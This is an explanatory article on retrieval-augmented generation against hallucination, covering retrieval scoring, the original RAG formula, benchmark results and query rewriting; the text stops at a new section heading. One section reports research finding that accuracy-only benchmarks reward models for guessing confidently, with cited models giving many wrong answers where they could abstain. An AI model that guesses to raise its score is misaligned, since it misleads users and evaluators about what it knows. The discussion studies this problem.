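# Retrieval-augmented generation against hallucination: query rewriting, self-reflective and corrective retrieval, and summary-tree indexes

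## What is a hallucination, and how does retrieval-augmented generation work?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It produces answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training, and some of those answers are wrong but read just like correct ones. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the text the model was supposed to work from. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a widely used remedy. A RAG system searches a text collection for material relevant to the question and passes it to the model with the question, and the model answers from that material. Answering from the parameters alone, without a search, is called closed-book answering.

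The definition covers two different faults. A factual error conflicts with the world. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. An unsupported claim departs from the source text, whether or not the claim is true. In another of their examples, a retrieved passage places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in mountain ranges. Much of the literature calls these two faults "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had already distinguished world knowledge from the provided source, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps that distinction. The older terms "intrinsic", for output that contradicts the source,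 and "extrinsic", for output that the source cannot confirm, partly overlap with these. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap as a sign that researchers have not settled their categories.

A model can make an unsupported claim without making a false one, and the reverse is also possible. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a model that writes that water is odorless when the passage states that it has a smell. The claim is true, but the passage doesn't support it. The reverse case matters more for retrieval. A model that faithfully repeats a mistaken passage tells the reader something false, even though the passage supports it.

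A model's skill at answering from memory is also a poor guide to its skill at staying within a given document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models both on closed-book questions and on whether their long answers stayed within a given document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the closed-book questions and 36.2% on the document test, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in its "thinking" mode, scored 29.0% and 61.8%. A RAG system relies more on the document skill than a model answering from memory does, so the better closed-book model is not automatically the better choice for one.

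### Why a model lacks the fact and answers anyway

Some knowledge was never in the training text, such as private documents and events after training ended. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Other facts appear in the training text only rarely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

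In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of that work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such answers to two causes, one in how developers train models and one in how they test them.

The training half rests on the fact that birthdays follow no pattern. A model can pick up spelling or grammar from regularities that recur millions of times, but nothing else in the training text implies that a given person was born on a given day. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with a job that looks easier, sorting true statements from false ones in a half-and-half mix. They prove that the error rate on the first is at least about twice the error rate on the second:

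$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model's output is an error, and err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of statements that the model wrongly sorts as valid or erroneous when its own probabilities are used to classify them. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training data, and ordinary training keeps it small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is also tiny, and almost nothing on the right-hand side offsets the sorting errors.

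As a rule of thumb, after the first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times. But the rule doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing references, since titles of books and articles also tend to recur, on web pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

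None of this means a model has to answer. A system that replied "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list would never hallucinate, and developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements. On this account, models still guess because of how they are scored. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer). A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If benchmarks instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would be better only above 75% confidence.

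The effect appears in real rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Scoring without such credit rewards guessing as a matter of simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from it, since developers also use other measures when they train and choose models.

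Retrieval can supply missing facts, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When its search finds nothing, a RAG system will probably still answer at least some of the time.

Further training can also teach a model the missing facts, but Tang and colleagues list three drawbacks: it requires access to the parameters, which the makers of closed models don't give; its cost grows with the amount of data; and it can damage what the model could already do. Replacing a text collection is much simpler, as Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) showed in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the term. They took 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked one model the same question about each, first with a copy of Wikipedia from the earlier date, then with one from the later date, without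 retraining the model in between. With the matching copy, the model named the right person about 70% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 copy, and to 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy.

### From documents to an answer

Before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into passages, which are short stretches of text that it stores and retrieves as single units. Many papers call them "chunks". Lewis and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 21 million non-overlapping passages of 100 words each. Splitting by word count is quick and predictable, but it sometimes splits a thought in two. Letting neighbouring passages overlap reduces this problem. Some later systems use a language model to find where the topic changes and split there, which requires an extra pass over the collection.

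The next part is the index, the data structure that makes the passages searchable. The retriever uses the index to score passages against a query and return the highest-scoring ones. Retrievers score passages in two main ways, by shared words or by similarity of meaning.

The standard method for shared words is BM25, a formula from classical search engines. For a query q and a passage d it adds up one term for each query word t:

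$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that occur in few passages and close to zero for words like "the". The count f(t,d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b are settings, often around 1.2 and 0.75. The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before, which limits how much a passage gains by repeating a single word. In a passage of average length with k₁ = 1.2, one occurrence counts 1.0, two count about 1.4 and ten count just under 2.0. The constant b controls how strongly the score penalizes long passages.

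BM25 is blind to paraphrase. A question about a "physician" gets nothing from a passage that only ever says "doctor". Embedding search, or dense retrieval, deals with this. An embedding is a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers, that represents a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One neural network turns every passage into a vector in advance, and the same network or a sibling does this to the query when it arrives. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

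$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

One can check this by hand with two-number vectors of length 1, for which the denominator is 1. A query at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is nearly the maximum of 1. The same query and a passage at (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which means they are unrelated. Lewis and colleagues used the dot product **q** · **d** without dividing by the lengths, which gives the same ranking whenever all the passage vectors are equally long. Comparing a query with 21 million vectors one by one would be slow, so their index finds the nearest ones approximately.

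Neither scoring method is best for every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, results fell sharply on open-domain questions but rose slightly on FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia. They guessed that this was because FEVER's claims contain many names, which suit exact matching. Tang and colleagues likewise describe keyword search as the safer choice for identifiers, proper names and code. They treat a hybrid, which runs both searches and merges the rankings, as a robust default.

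The system then keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top k. If k is too small, it may leave out the one passage that matters. In 71% of cases in Lewis and colleagues' FEVER runs, the top result came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90% at least one of the top ten did. But a large k fills the prompt with related but unhelpful passages, and models make poorer use of long, noisy contexts.

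The last part is the generator, the language model that writes the answer from the question and the passages (some papers call it the reader). In the simplest version, the system pastes the passages into the prompt above or below the question, perhaps with an instruction to answer from them. Fingleton, Siavash and Moin (2026), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Software Testing*, built such a pipeline to help models inspect code and write tests. It embeds about a thousand short Python programs, ranks them against the query by cosine similarity and gives the top k to the model. Searching once with the question as asked and then answering once is called single-step retrieval, and it is the baseline that more elaborate methods try to beat.

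### The formula of Lewis and colleagues

The original system did something more principled than pasting. Write x for the question, y for an answer and z for a passage. Lewis and colleagues treat the right passage as an unknown and average over the candidates:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's probability that z is the passage to use. The second is the generator's probability of the answer given z. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sharma, 2025) starts from a sum over the whole collection, which makes it easier to see that the approximation counts every passage outside the top k as zero.

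In an invented example, someone asks when the Harrow Street footbridge opened, and the right answer is 1931. The retriever returns a page of local history that gives the date, a newspaper item about repairs to the bridge, and a paragraph about a Harrow Street in another town. Their scores (the products **q** · **d**) are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the system raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 6, 3 and 1, and divides each result by their total.

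| Passage | Retrieval probability | Probability of "1931" given the passage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local history | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Repair notice | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Other town | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.61 |

The system gives "1931" a probability of 0.61. If the retriever had ranked the same passages in the opposite order, with 0.1 for the local history and 0.6 for the other town, the sum would drop to 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.21, even though the generator had not changed. If the retriever had kept its original ranking but the generator had misread the local history, so that its 0.9 became 0.4, the sum would be 0.31. In both cases the system is no longer confident of the right date, and its output alone does not show whether the retriever or the generator failed.

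The bottom row of passages contributes a little because the generator can still draw on its own parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

The formula also lets the retriever learn without anyone labelling the right passages. Training to raise the probability of the known correct answer also raises the score of any passage that makes that answer more likely than the average, and lowers the scores of the rest. In the footbridge case the average is 0.61, so the score of the local history (0.9) rises and the other two fall. Lewis and colleagues adjusted only the generator and the network that embeds the question. Adjusting the passage embeddings too would have meant recomputing the index repeatedly during training, and they found this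 unnecessary.

They also tried a variant that repeats the averaging at every word, so that one answer can draw on several passages. When asked to write a quiz clue about Hemingway, this version relied mainly on one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, the preference for any one passage faded, apparently because the generator could complete the titles from its parameters.

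Most later systems drop the sum and put all the passages in the prompt together, so the model computes p(y | x, z₁, …, z<sub>k</sub>) directly. This needs no joint training and works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including closed ones, which largely explains why it became the default. It also makes it easier to combine facts from different passages. However, it discards the retriever's probabilities. In the sum, a passage with weight 0.1 can change the answer only a little, but passages in a prompt carry no such weights, so the generator has to work out which ones to rely on.

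### Where the chain can break

A single pass through these steps has no way to recover from an early mistake. It can fail at five points:

1. The query is a poor search string. "How old is that bridge by the mill?" shares no useful word with a page headed "Harrow Street footbridge".
2. The corpus lacks the answer. If nobody put the local history in the collection, no retriever will find it.
3. The passages are irrelevant. The collection holds the right page, but the search returns the other town's Harrow Street.
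4. The evidence is scattered over a long text. Why the council took so long to build the bridge may emerge only from forty pages of minutes, no single passage of which answers the question.
5. The generator misuses good evidence. The passage gives 1929 for the start of work and 1931 for the opening, and the model writes 1929.

Scoring only the final answer doesn't show which of these failures occurred. Tang and colleagues make this point specifically about evidence that the search didn't find and evidence that the model didn't use. The difference matters in practice because a better retriever does nothing to fix the fifth failure, and a better generator does little to fix the second.

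Three families of methods change different stages of this process. In query rewriting, a model rephrases the question before the search into a form the retriever can match. Self-reflective and corrective retrieval act after the search. Self-RAG trains the generator to grade the passages and its own sentences, while Corrective RAG scores the passages and refines them or, when they are poor, searches the web. Summary trees, of which RAPTOR is the best known, change the index before any search takes place. They store summaries of groups of passages so that one retrieved unit can cover evidence from many pages.

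## How much does a single retrieval step reduce factual errors?

Under favourable conditions, a single search removes almost all factual errors. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) found that wrong answers fell from about 55% to about 2% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could search a collection that held nearly every answer. Other tests show gains of one or two percentage points, and some show losses. The results vary mainly with how much the model already knew and how often the search finds the answer, and partly with how the answers are scored.

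### What the tests measure

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA to test knowledge of obscure people, places and works. They drew about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a question with a template such as "Who was the director of…?" They also recorded the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often the web discusses that subject. Later papers often use only the 1,399 questions whose subjects get fewer than 100 views a month.

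Retrieval has less room to reduce errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, because models have already memorised many of the answers. Without retrieval, five models in *When Context Misleads* (2026) all scored above 60% on TriviaQA, but only in the mid-30s on Natural Questions.

Papers usually score both sets by checking whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. This favors rambling answers, since one that names three cities counts as correct if any of them matches the reference.

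HotpotQA consists of multi-hop questions, whose answers a system must assemble from two or more passages. A question might ask where the director of a certain film was born, when one page names the director and another gives the birthplace. The usual scores are exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "San Francisco 49ers" and the model writes "49ers", all of its words are correct (a precision of 1) but it has only one of the three it needed (a recall of 1/3). F1 combines the two:

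$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac13}{1+\tfrac13}=0.5$$

Longer answers need other scores. In the biography test, a model writes a short life of a named person, and FActScore splits the text into single facts and reports the share that a reference source supports. A biography with 15 of its 20 facts supported scores 75%. The supported share doesn't measure completeness, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than a full one.

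ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need a paragraph to answer, and it also tests citations. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Suppose an answer has three sentences, and only the first cites passages, one that fully supports it and one that is irrelevant. Recall is then 1/3 and precision is 1/2.

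The short-answer scores measure accuracy, not hallucination rates, and accuracy counts both wrong answers and abstentions as misses. In the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differed by only two points in accuracy but by 49 in their rate of wrong answers. This difference is visible because SimpleQA's graders record unattempted questions separately, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains. On a test that doesn't, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 50% could mean 20 points fewer wrong answers, or 20 points fewer abstentions and no change in wrong answers.

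### Results from 2023

The most widely copied comparison comes from *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which tested several ordinary models with and without retrieval as baselines for its own method. The retrieval versions simply put the top passages before the question. For short questions and biographies, the researchers added web search results to those from their embedding retriever. Each cell below gives the closed-book score, then the score with retrieval.

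| Model | PopQA, rare subjects | TriviaQA | PubHealth | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.7 → 38.2 | 30.5 → 42.5 | 34.2 → 30.0 | 44.5 → 78.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 23.6 → 46.7 | 54.5 → 64.1 | 49.8 → 40.2 | 45.8 → 76.6 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 20.0 → 51.8 | 59.3 → 59.8 | 49.4 → 52.1 | 55.9 → 79.9 |
| ChatGPT | 29.3 → 50.8 | 74.3 → 65.7 | 70.1 → 54.7 | 71.8 → not reported |

These models are several generations old, so the sizes of the changes matter less than their direction. On rare subjects, every model gained more than 20 points, and a 13-billion-parameter open model with retrieval slightly outscored ChatGPT with retrieval. The biography column is the closest to an error rate, because facts that the reference doesn't support are often false. For Llama 2 7B, the share of unsupported facts fell from 55.5% to 22.0%.

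Part of Llama 2 7B's gain from retrieval on PopQA probably has little to do with knowledge. Alpaca 7B is the same model with extra training in following instructions, and it scored nine points higher when neither model used retrieval. The plain model seems to have stored some answers that it failed to produce when prompted.

On TriviaQA, the gains from retrieval tend to be smaller for models that score higher without it. Llama 2 7B started at 30.5% and gained 12 points, while ChatGPT started at 74.3% and lost almost nine. This fits the idea that retrieval helps a model that lacks the answer and can harm one that has it. ChatGPT's new misses may be false claims repeated from bad passages or replies that the passages didn't contain the answer, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between them.

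The results on PubHealth, where models judge claims about public health, fit the idea less well. ChatGPT lost 15 points, but Alpaca 7B lost almost ten and Llama 2 7B lost four from a much lower starting score, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Asai and colleagues point out that these baselines do poorly when a model can't copy the answer from a passage. Passages rarely contain the verdict on a health claim word for word.

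Retrieval also did little to help the smaller models cite properly. On ASQA, Llama 2 7B with retrieval had a citation precision of 2.9% and a recall of 4.0%, compared with 65.1% and 76.6% for ChatGPT.

### Rare subjects and failed searches

Mallen and colleagues had already tested ten models on PopQA and found that accuracy generally rose with the popularity of each question's subject. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 (davinci-003), the strongest model in the study, got 19%. With retrieval, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without it.

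Popularity didn't predict accuracy on questions about which country a place is in, apparently because a model can often guess the country from the name. When asked for the colour of something, models tended to give the most common answer, such as red.

For GPT-3, retrieval raised accuracy on PopQA as a whole by seven points, from 34% to 41%. This modest net gain hides much larger movements in both directions. Retrieval fixed 17% of the answers and broke 10%. Mallen and colleagues gave the model only the single top passage, and they recorded how often that passage contained the right answer. It did so for 88% of the questions that retrieval fixed and for only 14% of those that it broke. Their figures imply the following split:

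| | Share of questions | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Passage lacks the answer | 58% | 22% | 11% |
| All questions | 100% | 34% | 41% |

A successful search raised accuracy by about 33 points. A failed search cut it in half, because the model abandoned answers that it would have got right by itself. The overall effect is a weighted difference between the two:

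$$\Delta = h\,(a_1-c_1)\;-\;(1-h)\,(c_0-a_0)$$

Here h is the hit rate, the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer. c and a are accuracy without and with retrieval, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark successful and failed searches. In this experiment, successful searches added about 13.6 points to overall accuracy and failed ones removed about 6.6. If the accuracies in the table stayed fixed, retrieval would leave overall accuracy unchanged at a hit rate of roughly 26%.

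The search has to succeed much more often to break even when a model already answers most questions correctly without it. In an invented example, a model gets 80% of a set of questions right without retrieval, a good passage raises that to 95%, and a bad one lowers it to 40%. A hit gains 15 points and a miss loses 40, so the search has to succeed about 73% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy. This is the most natural explanation for ChatGPT's loss on TriviaQA, though Asai and colleagues' table doesn't give the hit rates that would confirm it.

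Retrievers have trouble with rare subjects too, which limits the gains where models need help most. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that embedding retrievers do far worse than BM25 on simple questions about named entities, and generalise mainly to entities common in their training data. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that their embedding retriever beat BM25 on PopQA overall but did worse on the least popular subjects.

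### Newer models

The popularity effect persists in newer models, though not in all of them. *ADAM* (2025), a benchmark of biographical questions, reports about 65% accuracy for GPT-4 on the least-known people and over 90% on the best-known. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored just over 20% on the least-known. Retrieval helped small open models most, and it narrowed the gap between obscure and famous people without closing it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3.2 also recalled more about popular entities, and more accurately. Llama 4 Scout recalled very little at any level of popularity.

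Do Rosario and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how far errors can fall, because they counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, then ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, both with and without OpenAI's file search over those documents.

| GPT-5.4 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% |
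| With file search | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |

Abstentions fell as well, so the model didn't reduce errors by refusing more often. But this is close to a best case, because the collection held the answer to 982 of the 1,000 questions and contained only one document per question, which left little to confuse the search. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three RAG products in the study, though their product did not come first and they released the full logs.

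The products behaved differently on the remaining 18 questions, whose answers were not in the collection. Each product faced these questions three times, for 54 trials. The OpenAI system answered in 12 trials and was right in six. Google's Gemini system answered in 53, with 33 right answers and 20 false ones. Answering from memory in this way often works on public facts. The study by do Rosario and colleagues did not test private documents, but they expect fabrications there because the model has no correct memory to fall back on.

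Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, examined missing answers on a larger scale. They took a March 2025 copy of the Minecraft wiki and wrote 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with reasoning both on and off. One search that returned five passages raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%, with half credit for partly correct answers. The search found the passage each question was based on 91% of the time. Every configuration improved, though Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best closed-book score, improved least, from 54.1% to 76.2%.

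GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose by 36 points, from 37.7% to 73.9%. About 22 of those points came from attempting questions it had previously declined, and only about 15 came from better answers among its attempts. Reading the whole 36 points as a fall in false statements would overstate the benefit by a factor of more than two.

Retrieval could not supply the missing facts for the 300 unanswerable questions, but it made models more likely to abstain, raising the average share of proper abstentions from 17.1% to 56.4%. One question was about how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the frozen wiki covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Llama 3.3 70B answered "8" without retrieval (the right number is 4) and abstained with it. The passages probably helped by showing the model what the documentation did cover.

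About 30% of responses to the unanswerable questions still gave an unsupported answer, down from about half. In another 14%, the model said the item or feature did not exist, which it could not have known. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. When using retrieval, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning off abstained properly on 83.3% of these questions, while Qwen3-Next 80B did so on 13.0%.

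*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had reported that models abstain less with retrieval. This is consistent with Thakur and colleagues' results, because all of the paper's questions had answers, and most of the configurations Thakur and colleagues tested also abstained less on answerable questions. Retrieved text seems to make current models both more likely to answer and better at detecting when information is missing, which is a clear improvement over closed-book answering even though many false answers remain.

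Multi-hop questions benefit too, but less as the number of steps grows. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, averaged ten models over HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a harder set that labels its questions by the number of facts they chain together. The scores are F1:

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue, 2 steps | MuSiQue, 3 steps | MuSiQue, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 31.3 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 |
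| BM25 | 61.0 | 29.2 | 21.8 | 17.8 |
| Embedding search | 71.6 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 20.5 |

Embedding search added 40 F1 points on HotpotQA but only nine on four-step questions. A single search uses only the words of the question, and the passage needed for the last step may be about someone not mentioned in the question. These figures probably overstate the benefit of retrieval, since each search covered only the passages belonging to 1,000 questions rather than all of Wikipedia. F1 also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

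### When the model already knows

The clearest recent evidence that retrieval can be nearly useless comes from medicine. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin et al., 2026) tested five open models from 2024 on ten sets of medical questions, using four retrieval methods and four document collections. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. On multiple-choice exams, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and 77.3% to 80.9% with it, depending on the collection. Earlier work on larger models had reported improvements of up to 18%.

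Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' poor use of evidence. At least for the exams, their results also fit the simpler explanation that a model already getting more than 80% right has little room to improve and much more room to get worse. The largest gain on open-ended questions came when the collection searched matched the test. Llama 3.1 8B's score on BioASQ, whose questions are based on biomedical research papers, rose from 21.7 to 27.4 when the model could search abstracts of such papers. But that score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it is a poor measure of how many false statements the model made.

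Needless retrieval can lower accuracy without adding false statements. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model on questions about well-known people and things, and told it to answer only from the retrieved passages. Accuracy was 83.7% closed-book and about six points lower with retrieval. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory but replied "Not enough information" when the search missed. Given true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. The comparison isn't exact because the closed-book prompt was necessarily different, but in these cases the lost answers became abstentions rather than errors. Such a strict instruction loses some correct answers but also reduces unsupported ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

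One remedy is to skip the search when the model doesn't need it. Mallen and colleagues retrieved only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. Their best version, which also used background passages written by GPT-3, reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike. Selective retrieval also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because their memory was rarely more reliable than the search.

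A popularity threshold only works when a question names a subject whose page views the system can look up. A more general approach is to ask the model whether it knows the answer, and some current assistants decide when to search. Tang and colleagues warn that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. They describe Rowen, a method that asks the question again in different words, in another language or of another model, and searches only if the answers disagree. Agreement is a better signal than the model's own assessment, but a model can repeat the same mistake, and generating the extra answers may use more resources than the search they avoid.

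## When does rewriting the question help the search, and when does it hurt?

A failed search often makes a model's answer worse than no search would, so turning a miss into a hit both avoids that harm and gives the model useful information. Rewriting the question before the search is a simple way to attempt this because the rest of the system stays the same. It tends to help when the question and the documents use different words, or when the retriever is weak. It more often does harm when the retriever is strong and the question already matches the documents.

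### Rewrite-Retrieve-Read

Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, added a query-rewriting step before an ordinary RAG pipeline and called the result Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. They used ChatGPT as the main generator and Bing as the retriever. Outsiders can't retrain either one, but the researchers could still adapt the query.

In the simpler version, ChatGPT also does the rewriting. Its prompt contains one to three examples and an instruction to think step by step and write the search queries it needs, separated by semicolons. It may write one query, several or none. The system sends the queries to Bing and either collects the snippets on the results page or opens the linked pages and uses BM25 to keep the best-matching paragraphs. ChatGPT then answers from that text.

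The second version gives the rewriting to T5-large, a model with only 770 million parameters, which the researchers could train. Training has two stages. In the warm-up, ChatGPT rewrites the training questions, and T5 learns to imitate only those rewrites that led to a correct answer. For HotpotQA, this left about 37,500 examples out of 90,400. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, T5 writes a query, the system searches and answers, and T5 receives a reward that depends on the result. Training then makes well-rewarded queries more likely. The reward is

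$$R=\text{EM}+\lambda_f F_1+\lambda_h\,\text{Hit}-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

EM is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Hit is +1 if the retrieved text contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. Both λ weights are 1.0. The last term penalizes the rewriter for drifting, measured by how far its word probabilities (π<sub>θ</sub>) have moved from those it had after the warm-up (π<sub>0</sub>). Training adjusts the weight β to keep that distance near a target.

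Excluding the penalty, the reward for a correct answer after a successful search is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The reward for a correct answer from memory after a failed search is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for a completely wrong answer after a successful search. The reward therefore favors queries that retrieve supporting text, even when the generator can answer correctly from memory.

One HotpotQA question asks which 2017 film the youngest daughter of Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon made with the actors Douglas Smith and Lucien Laviscount. Searching with the original question didn't find the answer, and ChatGPT got it wrong. The question identifies the actress only through her mother, and it combines the search for her with the search for the film. ChatGPT's rewrite split these into two queries, "the youngest daughter of Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon" and "2017 film stars Douglas Smith and Lucien Laviscount". T5 produced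 a single keyword query beginning "Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon youngest daughter 2017 film". Searching with either rewrite found the answer, and ChatGPT then got it right. ChatGPT's second query alone might have been enough, since two co-stars and a year nearly identify a film.

The two rewriters sometimes produced different queries for the same question. For a question about which movie from 2000 features the song "All Star", ChatGPT's rewrite left out the word "song" and the search failed. The search succeeded with T5's rewrite, which kept the word.

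These are the exact-match scores on three question sets. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions with the ambiguous questions reworded to be specific.

| | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 32.36 | 42.10 | 41.94 |
| Single-step retrieval | 30.47 | 45.80 | 43.20 |
| Prompted rewriter (ChatGPT) | 32.80 | 46.40 | 46.00 |
| Trained rewriter (T5) | 34.38 | 47.80 | 45.72 |

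On HotpotQA, plain retrieval lowered accuracy below that of closed-book answering, and ChatGPT's rewriting brought it back to roughly the closed-book level. The trained rewriter scored two points above that level. Handa and Azad's models gained far more from retrieval on HotpotQA, but they searched a small pool of passages rather than the whole web.

The trained rewriter did slightly worse than ChatGPT on PopQA, a difference of two answers across 714 test questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, as both rewriter and generator, was better at identifying questions that needed no search. Part of the gain on PopQA may therefore come from skipping searches rather than from wording them better. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, ChatGPT's rewriting raised its own scores in three subject groups by 0.2 to 2.6 points but lowered its social science score from 78.2 to 76.4.

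The hit rates on AmbigNQ show where the improvement came from, and how much of it was lost before the final answer.

| Search on AmbigNQ | Hit rate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets, original question | 61.1 | 38.7 |
| Snippets, prompted rewriter | 63.5 | 39.8 |
| Full pages, original question | 76.4 | 45.8 |
| Full pages, prompted rewriter | 77.5 | 46.4 |
| Full pages, trained rewriter | 82.2 | 47.8 |

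Opening the pages instead of relying on Bing's snippets raised exact match by seven points, more than three times the gain from the best rewriter. With snippets alone, the system did worse than ChatGPT without search.

The trained rewriter raised the hit rate by almost six points but exact match by only two. On questions whose retrieved text already contained the answer, exact match was only 58.4, which Ma and colleagues treat as an approximate ceiling on what a better search could achieve with this generator. If that figure applies to the full-page setting, ChatGPT got only about 5% of questions right when the search missed. Each extra point of hit rate should then have added about half a point of exact match, for a gain of three points rather than two. Some of the extra hits may have been of little use, because a hit only requires the answer's words to appear somewhere in the text.

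Some of the gap below 100 comes from the scoring, since exact match counts a right answer as wrong if it is phrased differently. F1 on the same questions was 69.5. But the generator still answered many questions wrong after a successful search, and rewriting the query cannot fix those errors.

### Searching with a made-up answer

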